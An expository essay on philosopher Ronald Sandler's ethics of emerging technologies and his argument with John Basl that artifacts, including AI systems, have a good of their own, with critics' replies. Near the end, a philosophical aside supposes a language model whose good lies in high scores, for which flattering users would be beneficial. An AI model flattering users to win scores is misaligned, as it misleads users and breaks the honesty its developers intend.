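# Ronald Sandler on AI Ethics Capacity and the Moral Status of Artifacts

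## Who is Ronald Sandler, and how does he judge a new technology?

Ronald Sandler is a professor of philosophy at Northeastern University in Boston, where he chairs the Department of Philosophy and Religion and directs the Ethics Institute. He studies environmental ethics, the ethics of emerging technologies, ethical theory and Spinoza. Two parts of his work, both done with the Northeastern philosopher John Basl, bear directly on artificial intelligence (AI). One is an argument that things can go well or badly for some artifacts in their own right. The other is a 2019 guide to setting up ethics committees for data and AI. An artifact here is anything people have designed and made, from a thermostat to an AI system. A thing's moral status is how it counts morally, and so what moral agents owe it.

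Sandler came to these questions from environmental ethics. He earned his doctorate at the University of Wisconsin–Madison in 2001, and the earliest book listed on Northeastern University's page *Ronald Sandler* is *Environmental Virtue Ethics* (2005), a collection he edited with Philip Cafaro. He then wrote *Character and Environment: A Virtue-Oriented Approach to Environmental Ethics* (2007). A virtue-oriented approach starts from the character traits people should have toward the natural world, while other theories start from duties or consequences. Also in 2007, he and Phaedra Pezzullo edited a collection on environmental justice, which concerns who lives with pollution and who gets the benefits that come with it. *The Ethics of Species* (2012) deals with the value of species, and he has since written textbooks on food ethics and environmental ethics.

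### What a technology is for

Sandler set out his method in *Nanotechnology* (2009), a report on the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a joint venture of the Woodrow Wilson Center in Washington and the Pew Charitable Trusts, published it that January, when Congress was taking up the renewal of the federal research program, the National Nanotechnology Initiative. In the project's announcement of the report, Sandler said it was crucial to address the ethical issues at once. The program's planning documents covered safety and public education at length, but they usually gave the remaining ethical issues a few sentences at the end of a section. The report's examples are about nanotechnology, but the project's director, David Rejeski, wrote in the preface that the framework would serve for many other emerging technologies.

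Sandler thinks a society should want any emerging technology to contribute to human flourishing in socially just and environmentally sustainable ways. He derives five roles for ethics from this goal, "or something close to it."

People disagree about what flourishing, justice and sustainability mean, so ethicists have to help clarify the goal. They can also work with social scientists to identify problems that a technology might help solve, and the obstacles to solving them. Nanotechnology could greatly help the roughly 2.5 billion people who then lived on less than $2 a day. But researchers in rich countries had little incentive to work on those people's problems, and patents and bad distribution systems could keep useful inventions from reaching the poor.

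Ethics also provides standards for assessing particular projects. Sandler compares a synthetic biology project that is part of a biodefense program in a city center with an industry project on carbon-nanotube memory chips in a suburb. Both count as nanotechnology, but they differ in their aims, risks, beneficiaries and oversight, and only the biodefense project involves a practice that many people think is wrong. A judgment about nanotechnology in general would not help anyone decide about either project.

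Another role is to provide what Sandler calls ethical capacity: the tools, resources and expertise that help people and organizations make ethically informed decisions. His examples include professional codes of conduct, ethical frameworks, case studies, historical precedents, and people with experience of handling such issues. He distinguishes it from governmental capacity, such as legal authority and public trust, and from social capacity, such as schools, media and advocacy groups. Government needs this help because its authority covers only part of what a technology does, and because it often acts after others have. In the 1970s, for example, molecular biologists voluntarily suspended certain kinds of genetic research. The pause gave them time to think, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines afterwards.

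The remaining role is to set limits on means. Medical research on human subjects needs regulation however good its purpose.

Sandler does not rank the three parts of his goal. A technology that lengthens lives while widening inequality advances one part and sets back another, and he gives no rule for weighing the gain against the loss. He leaves that to further ethical argument and democratic politics, so his method is better at identifying ethical questions about a technology than at answering them.

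### Three reasons for putting ethics off

In 2006 a National Research Council review of the federal nanotechnology program concluded that ethical considerations specific to the field had "not come into focus." Sandler treats this as a typical example of the view that it is too soon to tell. Its proponents reason that there is nothing wrong with manipulating matter on a very small scale and that few products exist yet, so ethicists have nothing definite to assess.

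Sandler answers that an issue can deserve attention without being new. Philosophers skeptical of "nanoethics" had already argued that none of its issues was unique to nanotechnology, and he can accept this without weakening his argument. People can also base predictions on their experience with earlier technologies and on what they know about the main features of nanotechnology and the institutions it will enter. Those who try to anticipate its safety hazards rely on the same information. Sandler does accept that nanotechnology's ethical *implications*, the federal program's preferred word, remain undetermined. Implications are outcomes, and the reason to address the issues early is to influence them.

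Sandler sees some truth in the belief that the nanotechnology revolution is inevitably good. American life expectancy at birth rose from 47 years in 1900 to 78 in 2005, and technology played a large part in that. But many of the gains came only after labor and environmental movements fought for new laws and agencies. Sandler also doubts that the gains are sustainable, because industrial production uses up natural resources so quickly. Nor have they reached everyone, since 1.1 billion people still lacked drinkable water. Even if innovation as a whole is unstoppable, decisions about funding and patents affect which technologies arrive and who gets them.

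The third misconception is that the purpose of technology ethics is to secure public acceptance. This treats opposition as a misunderstanding for experts to correct. Sandler replies that people's concerns are often well informed, and that scientists and business leaders know what is possible and what it would take, but have no special authority on what a society ought to pursue or who should bear the burdens. He thinks those questions belong in public debate. Treating ethics as public relations also neglects its other uses, such as identifying the barriers that keep a good technology from the people who need it.

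### Judging a technology in its setting

Sandler sorts the issues into five types by what causes them. He presents this as one useful typology among others, and an issue can belong to more than one type.

Social context issues arise when a technology enters a society that already has a problem. The technology can make that problem worse, or sometimes better. Sandler's main example is environmental justice. Producing nanomaterials in volume will require new factories and waste sites. In his scenario, most of these are built in or near poor and minority communities, where such facilities already tend to be.

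He bases the scenario on studies of existing hazards. He cites a 2005 study in which Faber and Krieg found that low-income communities in Massachusetts (median annual income below $39,525) had a cumulative rate of exposure to hazardous facilities and sites 2.5 to 4 times that of higher-income communities. Communities with more than 25 percent minority residents had a rate over 20 times that of communities with less than 5 percent. Sandler adds that race has an effect beyond that of class. The larger gap by race suggests this, but the ratios cannot prove it because each sorts communities by only one factor. He argues that unequal burdens need a justification under nearly every theory of justice, and that race and class do not qualify as one under any theory.

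Sandler holds that nobody can identify a technology's ethical issues by studying the technology alone. Manufacturing at the nanometer scale, for example, is not unjust in itself, so an ethicist who examined only the process would find no problem of environmental justice. But a factory using that process in Massachusetts in 2005 might well have added to an unjust distribution of pollution.

It also limits what better engineering can do. Nanotechnology might help by providing cleaner energy or better pollution monitoring, but it cannot undo zoning left over from segregation, discriminatory lending, or the weak political position of the affected communities. Those problems need a political response. Sandler's example is President Clinton's 1994 order that federal agencies make environmental justice part of their mission. Ten years later, the inspector general of the Environmental Protection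 Agency found that the agency had still not done so.

One could object that, on this view, nanotechnology can't be developed responsibly until American society is repaired. Sandler anticipates this objection and calls it the perfectionist fallacy, because being unable to solve a problem completely is no reason to leave it alone. A narrower doubt is that his figures cover existing hazardous sites, and in 2009 he could only make a reasonable forecast of where nanotechnology plants would go.

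### The other four types, and what can wait

A technology raises contested moral issues when it involves a practice that many citizens want to prohibit. Sandler's example is research that creates new forms of life, which some people reject as playing God. He does not say whether they are right, but he says such objections seldom rest on ignorance, because a person can think it wrong to put human DNA into an emptied animal egg without knowing how the laboratory does it. More science education will therefore not end such disagreements.

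Sandler wants debate over new technologies to be productive, and he offers a bad precedent and a better one. The bad precedent is the dispute over genetically modified crops. Scientists and companies blamed resistance on misinformation, entrenched opponents would not distinguish one crop from another, and the deadlock did considerable harm to all sides. The better precedent is embryonic stem cell research, where moral objections contributed to limits on federal funding. States and private institutions then funded the research themselves, the public debated it in many forums, and scientists looked for methods that would avoid the objections.

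Technoculture issues come from the role that a society gives to technology. Sandler's example is the techno-fix, which treats the effects of a problem and leaves its cause in place. About a quarter of the children in Harlem and Washington Heights, in upper Manhattan, had asthma, and the same neighborhoods contained three-quarters of Manhattan's diesel bus depots. Sandler imagines a federal program that responds by searching for the genes that make residents susceptible. Activists in the scenario, whose concerns he takes from a real symposium, reply that moving the depots or cleaning up the buses would be cheaper, quicker and more likely to work. Sandler worries that a techno-fix may draw money away from the simpler remedy or become the excuse for not trying it, though he does not object to the genetic research itself.

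Form of life issues arise when a technology changes the facts on which social norms rest. In his reference entry *Technology*, Sandler writes that technology partly constitutes the practices that rely on it, so a new device can change what people are doing as well as how well they do it. The 2009 report uses longer life as its example. If medicine added five or ten healthy years to the average life span, people would have to reconsider when to marry, who looks after whom, and how to pay for Medicare, even if the change were entirely welcome.

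Transformational issues are more fundamental. For example, a drug or genetic change that raised human intelligence far beyond its present range would make human nature, which ethics has always been able to take as given, a matter of choice. Sandler also counts self-aware artificial intelligences and the moral status of some artifacts as transformational issues.

Sandler thinks people can act now on social context issues and contested moral issues. Researchers already understand many of the causes of social context issues, and Congress and agencies such as the NIH have authority over many contested moral issues. People can also act on many technoculture issues, for example by creating patent exceptions for humanitarian uses, but they can change a society's attitudes to technology only indirectly, through things like education. Form of life issues are harder to predict, with exceptions such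 as the effect of longer lives on Medicare. People can do least about transformational issues, and Sandler warns against letting them crowd out the rest. But he doesn't want people to dismiss them, and he thinks it is not too early to start building ethical capacity for them with scenario exercises, case studies and people who know the subject.

### From one technology to many

Sandler covered a wider range of topics in *Ethics and Emerging Technologies* (2014), an anthology he edited for students. According to the publisher's description, people embrace most new technologies with little reflection, and when one does cause alarm, they often lack the language and concepts to discuss it. The book is meant to supply both, which makes it an example of ethical capacity in the 2009 report's sense.

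Its 37 chapters fall into nine parts. The first contains general essays on technology, and the rest cover reproduction, medicine, human enhancement, information technology, robotics and AI, the environment, agriculture, and synthetic life. Sandler included people who disagree sharply, such as Leon Kass ("Preventing a Brave New World") and Nick Bostrom ("Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up"). Basl wrote a chapter on artificial consciousness, and Sandler and Tamara Garcia wrote one called "Enhancing Justice?"

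*Ethics and Emerging Technologies* opens with a long introduction in which Sandler presents a framework for analyzing the ethical dimensions of emerging technologies. He sorts the chapters by type of technology, rather than by type of issue as he did in the 2009 report, so the social context issues are spread across the book. Unequal access, for instance, comes up under medicine in a chapter on essential drugs and again under information technology in one on the digital divide. This arrangement suits a course that covers one technology a week, but the 2009 typology is better for following a single problem through several technologies.

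Laura Cabrera Trujillo reviewed Sandler's anthology for the journal *NanoEthics* in 2015. In a passage the publisher quotes, she recommended it to people who had focused on the ethics of nanotechnology, as a starting point for comparing the key ethical issues in different areas of technology.

### De-extinction as a "moral distraction"

Much of the press coverage collected on Northeastern University's news page *Ronald Sandler* is about de-extinction, the attempt to bring back species that have died out. In 2025 a US company announced that it had done this with the dire wolf. Speaking to the news agency AFP, Sandler raised the concern that the technique might lead to "moral distraction" from the causes of extinction, such as climate change and habitat loss. Sandler was blunter about an earlier plan to recreate the mammoth, saying that having mammoths "isn't going to solve any of those problems."

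This closely resembles the complaint about asthma genes in Harlem. Sandler had already used species decline as an example in 2009, when he listed captive breeding and relocating threatened animals among the technical remedies that societies prefer to changing how they produce and consume.

Sandler does not reject de-extinction outright, but he wants to know which measures would do most for conservation, according to comments that Northeastern University reproduces from a story about the Tasmanian tiger. He told another reporter that, by that standard, the benefits will almost never favor de-extinction, though the analysis varies from species to species. He is also relaxed about some kinds of biological intervention. When asked about a plan to chemically alter an invasive trout to save a native species, he said it was not a radical departure from what conservationists generally try to do.

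Sandler explained the reason for this openness in a lecture at Northeastern. As Moulton reports in *Is it Ethical to Bioengineer Plants and Animals to Stop or Reverse Extinction?*, he started from the premise that people should avoid causing extinctions because species and biodiversity are valuable. Conservationists have therefore favored work on places: protecting habitats, restoring damaged land, and removing invasive species. But extinctions have risen from a historical rate of fewer than 30 species a year to hundreds or thousands, mainly because of habitat loss and the direct taking of animals, as in industrial fishing. Protecting places may no longer be enough on its own, so there is reason to look at new tools.

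Habitat loss and overfishing are no reason to recreate the dire wolf in particular, since a new dire wolf would reduce neither. Sandler fears that the project distracts from conservation, but how much harm this does depends on whether the money and attention would otherwise have gone to habitats, which his remarks leave open. If investors would never have paid for a wetland, the harm is smaller than he fears.

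## Can a thing that feels nothing have a good of its own?

In 2009 Sandler placed the moral status of some artifacts among the transformational issues, the ones people can do least about. He and Basl took up part of that question in *The Good of Non-Sentient Entities* (2013). Synthetic biology had made it less remote. In 2010 a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute reported a bacterial cell running on a genome it had synthesized chemically, and other researchers were trying to assemble living cells from nonliving matter. Such work aims to produce synthetic organisms, which are also artifacts because people design and build them.

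Pouring acid on a plant harms the plant, but dropping a laptop seems to harm only its owner. Biocentrists, who hold that every living thing counts morally, have relied on that contrast. They think organisms have a good of their own, meaning that things can benefit or harm them without reference to the good of anything else, and that artifacts have no such good. A synthetic bacterium is awkward for environmental ethics because it is both an organism and an artifact. Basl and Sandler asked whether it has a good of its own, and they ended up denying that organisms and artifacts differ in this respect.

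### The sugar maple

Peter Singer and others hold that only a being that can feel has interests, since a tree cannot care what happens to it. Basl and Sandler reply that something can be in a being's interest even if the being takes no interest in it, which would require a mind. Sunlight is in a sugar maple's interest, and acid rain is against it, even if nobody knows that the tree exists. Likewise, getting vitamin C is in the interest of a person who has never heard of it.

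The distinction shows only that the claim about the maple makes sense, and something still has to make it true. If it is bad for a maple when acid rain strips its leaves in late summer, the reason can't be that maples like to keep their leaves until autumn, because maples don't like anything. The reason also can't be that people enjoy the foliage, because then the good would belong to the people.

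Basl and Sandler answer that the maple has teleological organization, meaning that its parts and processes are there for the sake of certain ends. They think natural selection justifies talk of purposes in nature. For example, nectar attracts animals that spread pollen. Today's flowers have nectar because it had that effect for their ancestors, so the nectar is for attracting pollinators. This is the etiological account of teleology, on which a thing has ends because nature or a designer selected its parts for their effects. It descends from the philosopher Larry Wright's 1973 analysis of functions.

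Other accounts define a part's function by what it currently contributes to a larger system, or to an organism's chances of surviving and reproducing. Basl and Sandler think "function" has several legitimate senses, including these, but that only the etiological one supplies a purpose. A heart, for instance, pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. Pumping explains why animals have hearts, so a heart that can't pump has failed at something, while a silent one that pumps well has not.

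Basl and Sandler hold that any teleologically organized thing has a good of its own, and that its ends determine what that good consists of. They call this the sufficiency thesis. On this view, whatever helps the maple achieve its ends is good for it, and whatever hinders it is bad.

### The same argument for a wheelbarrow

Nothing in this reasoning mentions being alive, so Basl and Sandler run it again for ordinary artifacts.

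| | Non-sentient organisms | Artifacts |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | Natural selection preserved their parts and processes because of the effects these had in their ancestors. | People chose their parts and processes because of effects that serve human ends. |
| Premise 2 | Anything whose parts and processes have such a selection history is teleologically organized. | The same. |
| Premise 3 | Anything teleologically organized has a good of its own. | The same. |
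| Conclusion | Non-sentient organisms have a good of their own. | Almost all artifacts have a good of their own. |

Almost all artifacts have the features they do for a reason, except those someone produced by accident. There is a reason a wheelbarrow has two handles about three feet apart and a thermos has a lid. By this test, synthetic organisms easily qualify as having a good of their own, but so do chairs, bombs and thermostats, which Basl and Sandler admit is counterintuitive.

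They take the first premise to be plainly true in both versions, which leaves three responses. One can reject the etiological account of teleology (premise 2), reject the sufficiency thesis (premise 3), or accept that artifacts have a good of their own. They try rejecting each of these two premises before accepting the conclusion.

### A leaking hose, a kicked dog and an instant flower

Christopher Boorse attacked Wright's analysis in 1976 with two cases. In one, a scientist has connected a laser to a supply of chlorine gas with a rubber hose. He notices a break in the hose, but the escaping gas knocks him out before he can fix it. The break is still there because it releases gas, so Wright's analysis implies that releasing gas is the break's function, which is absurd.

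Basl and Sandler answer that the gas explains why the break in the hose persists, whereas teleology depends on why a thing came to exist. They imagine a new predator that eats nectar and kills any flower without it. Nectar now keeps the surviving flowers alive, but feeding the predator is not what nectar is for. This answer handles the hose case but does less well against one that Mark Bedau raised later, in which populations of clay crystals copy themselves and meet the conditions for natural selection. Today's crystals exist because of what earlier ones did, yet hardly anyone thinks that crystals have purposes.

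Boorse's other case is a man who kicks a barking dog and breaks its leg in order to cause it pain, which raises the question of whether causing pain is the function of the fracture. Basl and Sandler distinguish the function *of* a thing from its functioning *as* something. A laptop can function as a doorstop without that being what laptops are for. So an intention and an action are not enough to create a function. Basl and Sandler say they know of no well-developed account of what else is needed, and they don't offer one. They conclude only that the dog is not clearly a counterexample. The missing account matters more to them than it would to a biocentrist who cares only about trees, because the ends of every artifact depend on it.

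The most troubling case is an organism that comes together by chance. Suppose an "instant" flower is identical, inside and out, to one growing in a meadow. It makes nectar, attracts pollinators and photosynthesizes. But it has no selection history, so on the etiological account it has no ends and no good of its own. Basl and Sandler grant that this is hard to believe, since two identical things in the same surroundings ought to have the same good. They reply that it is also plausible that acid rain is bad for maples, and that the etiological account is the best explanation available, so giving it up would leave no explanation at all.

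As it stands, this is a weak reply. The intuition it protects also applies to the instant flower, which acid would seem to harm as much as it harms the flower in the meadow. Basl had already defended the verdict more directly in *Nothing good will come from giving up on aetiological accounts of teleology* (2012). He imagines throwing gears over his shoulder while looking for a tool, and by chance they land in the form of a clock. Basl argues that this "instant clock" is not for telling time, and that leaving it unwound doesn't frustrate any purpose. He adds that a dog that popped into existence would still have psychological interests, so torturing it would still be bad for it. The example is persuasive about clocks, but it carries over to flowers only if clocks and flowers get their purposes from the same kind of source, which a critic would dispute.

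### Looking for a difference

Even if the etiological account is right, artifacts might lack a good of their own because they lack some further feature that organisms have and that a good requires. Basl and Sandler go through the candidates for this feature.

Being alive is the obvious difference between organisms and artifacts. They object that citing it only restates the conclusion unless someone can say why life matters here. Biocentrists who explain why usually point to internal organization and goal-directedness, which artifacts also have.

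Organisms are also dynamic. They respond to disturbances, repair themselves and metabolize. But a computer speeds up its fan when it gets hot and quarantines infected files. The only one of these traits it lacks is metabolism, and Basl and Sandler suspect that metabolizing is just a minimal condition of being alive, which would make this the previous candidate again. They show that being dynamic doesn't separate organisms from artifacts, but not that it is irrelevant to having a good. Someone could still use it to draw the line elsewhere, granting a good to the computer but not to the coffee mug.

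Basl and Sandler argue against the view that only things with a natural origin can have a good of their own, a view that appeals to many environmental ethicists. They describe a bacterium whose genome engineers have cut down to the genes it needs to survive, repair itself and reproduce. Taking away its nutrients reduces its capacity to do these things. It is hard to see why this would not be bad for the bacterium just because engineers altered its genome.

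The most promising distinction comes from the biocentrist Paul Taylor, who called a machine's goals derivative and a living thing's goals original. Basl and Sandler find two ideas in this. One is that we can't explain an artifact's ends without mentioning something outside it, such as the clockmaker's intention to build an accurate clock. But we also can't explain why poison ivy secretes toxins without mentioning the animals that would otherwise eat it.

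To answer the objection that intentions in particular are the problem, they ask us to imagine parents who use genetics and upbringing to predispose their child to want a career in music. The child grows up wanting to be a musician and works toward it. The parents' intentions explain why the child has this goal, but the goal is still the child's, so where a goal came from doesn't settle whose it is.

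The other idea is that people make artifacts to use them. But people also bred blueberry bushes for bigger crops and better fruit, and alkaline soil is still bad for the bushes because it stunts them and leaves them vulnerable to pests and disease.

These examples show that having an outside origin or an intended use doesn't deprive a thing of a good of its own. They don't show that a coffee mug has one, because most biocentrists already think the child and the bush do. Basl and Sandler anticipate this objection and reply that anyone who says intended use rules out a good for mugs but not for bushes has gone back to relying on the difference between living and nonliving things. That is a fair reply to someone who has no other difference to offer. Their case therefore depends on their list of distinctions being complete, and they say only that they covered every plausible one they knew of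 or could think of.

### Pans left in the sink

Basl and Sandler accept that artifacts have a good of their own, and they try to make this conclusion less strange. People already say that water is bad for electronics. They think sitting in water would still be bad for cast-iron pans, and rust would still be bad for cars, even if humans had died out. They suspect that people resist the idea because they fear having to weigh the interests of thermostats. That doesn't follow, because having a good of its own is necessary but not sufficient for a thing to be directly morally considerable. Anyone who rejects the etiological account can avoid the conclusion, but then needs another explanation of how a tree can have a good.

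Critics call this difficulty the problem of scope, because a theory built for trees also covers thermostats. Dussault (2018), in *Welfare, Health, and the Moral Considerability of Nonsentient Biological Entities*, calls the argument that uses this problem against biocentrists the "reductio ad artificium". Most participants have treated the result as a reason to repair or abandon the theory, but Basl and Sandler accept the result.

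### Holm and Basl on a cell called Arto

In *Biological interests, normative functions, and synthetic biology* (2012), the philosopher Sune Holm criticizes Gary Varner, who had denied that artifacts have interests by counting only *natural* selection as a source of them. Holm imagines Arto, a cell that scientists have built from nonliving materials and that can only maintain itself and reproduce. Its membrane filters what goes in and out. If the membrane tears, that seems bad for Arto, just as it would be for a yeast cell. Yet Arto has no evolutionary history, so on Varner's account it has no interests. Holm proposes to drop the requirement of a history and say that a thing is in an organism's interest if it contributes to the organism's self-maintenance.

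In his reply, Basl agrees that this refutes Varner but denies that it undermines the etiological account. He argues that design is also a kind of selection. Arto's designers chose the membrane for its filtering, so filtering is its function, and Arto has interests after all. He also argues that Holm's alternative grants interests more widely than his own account does. A candle flame keeps itself hot enough to go on burning, and a hurricane also sustains itself, so on Holm's account both may have interests. Holm had acknowledged and accepted this, arguing that such interests need not matter morally.

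Basl's repair works for Arto but doesn't help with the instant flower, which Holm's account can handle because the flower maintains itself. Holm also raises a case that becomes a bigger problem under Basl's repair. Researchers have engineered mice to carry a gene that gives them cancer. If design counts as selection, causing cancer is one of the ends of the mouse's parts, though cancer is plainly not in the mouse's interest. Holm later criticized Basl and Sandler's own position for relying on selection, in *Teleology and biocentrism* (2017). Hoffmann, whom Moosavi discusses alongside Holm in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, also sees promise in self-maintenance, but points out that the approach needs a definition of the biological "self" being maintained.

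### Is it good for a bomb to explode?

Katie McShane's *Against etiological function accounts of interests* (2019) generalizes the cancer problem. McShane describes a plant whose leaf pores evolved to release a lot of water in a warm, moist climate. If the climate becomes cool and dry, releasing that much water may kill the plant, even though selection favored it. McShane also gives an example of an artifact, a car with a button whose purpose is to blow it up. It would be odd to say that the car benefits when the button works.

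Basl answers the plant case in his 2019 book by arguing that the plant's ends are nested. The pores serve water release, but water release serves survival, so what threatens survival can still be bad for the plant. A similar defense can be made for the car, because an explosion ends its usefulness as transport. But a bomb, one of Basl and Sandler's own examples, has no other purpose, so on their account exploding is good for it. They could accept this as one more surprise, but then the rusting pans lose some of their force as evidence. The pans seemed convincing because what damages a pan also defeats its purpose. Exploding destroys a bomb but fulfills its purpose, and intuitively it still seems bad for the bomb.

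McShane also questions why Holm thinks a thing must maintain itself before it can be harmed, since people who depend on others to survive are at least as vulnerable to harm as anyone else.

Dussault thinks the dispute over artifacts is too narrow because it does not address whether a good based on function is welfare in any sense. A honeybee's sting functions to protect the hive, but using it typically kills the bee, so a bee with a defective sting might well live longer and suffer less. Drawing on Wayne Sumner's theory of welfare, Dussault concludes that having parts that work properly is different from having a life that goes well for the one living it. Dussault proposes that biocentrists have been describing health rather than welfare, and that health may be enough to make an organism a candidate for moral consideration.

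Dussault aims this argument at Varner, but it applies to Basl and Sandler too. If it is right, they have shown only that a thermostat can be in better or worse working order, which few people would have denied.

### Moosavi's difference

Moosavi makes the most direct attempt to supply the difference that Basl and Sandler could not find. Moosavi argues that they go wrong in assuming that purely descriptive facts about selection can generate ends and then a good. Even if something has an end, it may not be the thing that benefits when that end is achieved. An exercise routine has the purpose of making someone fitter, but the routine gains nothing from it. Similarly, a heart has the end of pumping blood, but it is the animal that benefits.

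Moosavi therefore begins with the beneficiary. On a value-based view of functions, which Bedau and others defend, calling something a function presupposes that its performance is good for someone or something. A heart's function is good for the organism, and a car's is good for us. A car can make noise and pollute the air as well as carry people, but carrying people counts as its function partly because people find it useful. This gives Taylor's word "derivative" a new meaning. Basl and Sandler had asked whether human intentions *cause* an artifact to have its ends, whereas Moosavi claims that human ends are part of what makes them ends at all. The child musician's ambition would still be an ambition if the parents vanished, but a car with no connection to human purposes would have no ends, only various things it could do.

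On this account, synthetic organisms have ends of their own, which is the result most people would want. Breeders gave the Merino sheep its long wool for textiles, so producing wool is a derivative end. The sheep's survival and growth are not derivative, and they would remain its ends even if nobody wore wool.

This is a better answer to the argument for artifacts than any that Basl and Sandler considered, and it explains why the bomb doesn't benefit from exploding. But Moosavi acknowledges that it works only if functions in biology involve value from the start, which many philosophers of biology reject as unscientific. It also gives up something Basl and Sandler hoped to get from the etiological account, a way to work out what is good for a maple from the history of its parts without first assuming that anything is good for it. On Moosavi's version, someone who says that a maple's roots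 have the function of absorbing water has already assumed that something benefits when they do.

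## What does Sandler's work imply about the moral status of AI systems?

If Basl and Sandler are right, AI systems already have a good of their own, because almost all artifacts do. It doesn't follow that anyone owes them anything. A thing is directly morally considerable only if it has interests and moral agents ought to take them into account, and Basl and Sandler's 2013 argument addresses only the first condition. They say that an artifact's good may have a weaker claim on us than a plant's, or none, and they leave open which is true.

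### When a good calls for a response

Sandler had already worked out an approach to such questions in his 2007 book, *Character and Environment*. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review, he holds that every living individual has a good of its own and inherent worth, and that sentient beings have a stronger claim to our attention because they can feel pleasure and pain. Inherent worth is much the same as direct moral considerability. Basl, who cites Sandler for the term in *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)* (2014), defines it as the status a thing has because it has a welfare made up of interests that count morally. Sandler thinks species and ecosystems are too loosely integrated to have a good of their own, so they don't have this status.

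People can't work out what to do from inherent worth alone, so Sandler turns to the virtues. For him, these are the character traits that promote human flourishing and those that help people respond well to goods unconnected with human welfare, such as the preservation of a remote species. Each virtue includes rules for action. Compassion, for instance, includes a rule to help relieve other people's suffering when doing so takes little sacrifice. Sandler doesn't rank the virtues, so people have to use judgment when virtues conflict. He thinks people can't show wild animals all the compassion they show their pets, because protecting every animal from predators and disease would be incompatible with human flourishing.

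On this approach, an artifact's good matters only if some virtue responds to it. Compassion doesn't respond to a thermostat's good, since a thermostat can't suffer. A disposition against wanton destruction might respond to an artifact's good, because there seems to be something wrong with a person who smashes working machines for fun. But the person may only be wasteful, or likely to become violent toward people, in which case the machine's good wouldn't help explain what is wrong.

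Sandler's 2007 and 2013 positions are also hard to reconcile. In 2007 he held that all living things have inherent worth, but in 2013 he and Basl argued that being alive doesn't explain why something has a good. He could still say that being alive explains why a thing's good matters morally, but he would need a reason. The usual reason is that organisms are organized toward ends of their own, and on the 2013 argument that is true of thermostats too. Without a new reason, he would have to grant thermostats some worth or deny it to maples. Basl, writing alone, took the second option in *The Death of the Ethic of Life* (2019), where he argues against the view that all living things deserve moral concern, partly on the ground that its best defense would extend to artifacts.

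### Living things that people made

In 2012 Sandler published two articles on the value of living artifacts. In one of them, *Is artefactualness a value-relevant property of living things?*, Sandler asks whether being an artifact makes any difference to the intrinsic value of a living thing. The question arises because two common views conflict when applied to living artifacts. People often regard artifacts as mere things, valuable only for their uses, but they regard at least some living things as valuable in themselves, sometimes precisely because these are natural.

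In *The Value of Artefactual Organisms* (2012), Sandler and Luke Simons consider natural value, inherent worth and intrinsic value separately. Natural value comes from being independent of human design and control and connected to evolutionary history. It is a matter of degree, since a deep-sea fish is more natural than a suburban deer, which is more natural than a genetically modified crop. Intrinsic value is broader than inherent worth, because a canyon might be valuable for its own sake even though nothing can benefit or harm it.

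Sandler and Simons use this division to answer an argument by the philosopher Christopher Preston. He held that environmental ethicists who value naturalness ought to oppose synthetic organisms, because such organisms break the chain of descent with modification that links all other life. Sandler and Simons think this conclusion is unwarranted. In their view, some synthetic organisms may at most have little or no natural value, at least in the early generations, and this does not show that they lack inherent worth. Their conclusions about the value of artifactual organisms are largely favorable, though they say their ethical evaluation is incomplete.

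An AI system would have almost no natural value, but on Sandler and Simons's approach that doesn't settle whether it has inherent worth. In *Nonhuman Value*, Owe, Baum and Coeckelbergh (2022) describe a similar choice about artificial life in general. Artificial life may have no value if life is valuable because it exists in a wild state, but being artificial may be irrelevant if life is valuable because it strives toward its own ends. They suggest that some computer programs could strive in a comparable way.

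Basl and Sandler also wrote a book chapter on synthetic organisms. A reviewer for EMBS, a society for engineering in medicine and biology, was troubled that, by their argument, artifacts have inherent worth. The 2013 paper does not claim that artifacts have such worth.

### What Sandler has said about AI

Sandler's most direct remark on the subject is in the 2009 report, where he says that creating self-aware and autonomous AIs, which he calls "artifactual persons", could force people to reconsider the moral status of some artifacts. Self-awareness and autonomy are a far more demanding standard than having a good of one's own, since even a thermostat, which is not a person, meets the 2013 criteria for the latter.

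Ten years later, at an event in Seattle, Sandler applied his general goal for technology to AI (Northeastern University, *Northeastern’s Seattle Campus convenes leaders in business, government, and academia*, 2019). The goal concerns what AI does for people and does not address whether anything could be good for the AI. No later statement by Sandler on the moral status of AI has been found, even from 2023 to 2026, when chatbots led to much more discussion of the subject.

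### A language model as an example

One can apply the 2013 criteria to a large language model, though what follows is an inference from them and not Sandler's view. Such a model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, which a computer repeatedly changes during training to make the model better at predicting the next word in a text. Further training then favors answers that people or automated graders score highly.

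The model easily qualifies as having a good of its own. Its parameters have their values because of the effects of those values, and engineers chose the training method to get such effects. Basl and Sandler count a designer's choices as selection, which is how a wheelbarrow qualifies. The model therefore qualifies even if training, which adjusts a single model instead of selecting among many, resembles natural selection only loosely.

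It is much harder to say what the model's good consists of. If its end is to predict text, then corrupting its parameters is bad for it. If its end is to get high scores, then flattering a user is good for it whenever flattery scores well, even if the company wanted it to be honest. The lack of a developed account of artifact functions is a more serious problem here than it was for the dog's broken leg, because no engineer chose any particular parameter. Switching the model off overnight would not harm it, but deleting it would presumably be bad for it in the way that catching fire is bad for a computer, since its parts could no longer do what they are for.

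None of this depends on whether the model is conscious, because on the 2013 account a thing's good depends on its past, whereas consciousness seems to depend on what is happening in it now. Suppose a random number generator happened to produce the same parameters. Like the instant flower, this copy would have no good of its own. But if the trained model were conscious, the copy would presumably be conscious too when run on the same hardware, because it would be performing the same computations.

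Basl and Sandler set sentient synthetic organisms aside. They thought such organisms were a long way off, and that mental capacities make it easier to explain how a being can have a good. A conscious language model could have one good based on what its parameters are for and another based on its mental capacities, and the two could conflict. For example, its parameters might be for answering questions while it hated answering them.

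### Basl on machines that don't mind

Basl discusses this kind of conflict in his 2014 article. He distinguishes psychological interests, which a being has because of its mental capacities, from "teleo interests", which a thing has because it is teleologically organized. He argues that if plants have teleo interests, so do machines. But he thinks people can ignore machines' teleo interests for practical purposes.

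One reason is that people mostly use machines for their intended purpose, so conflicts are uncommon. When there is a conflict, Basl argues, any legitimate psychological interest takes precedence. For example, a person who doesn't want children may have an operation that stops healthy reproductive organs from working. Basl thinks this holds no matter how many organisms are destroyed. He imagines biologists growing and then destroying a million trees to learn something important about the origins of plant life, which he thinks would be permissible if it had no other bad effects. He concludes that people may recycle their computers "with impunity."

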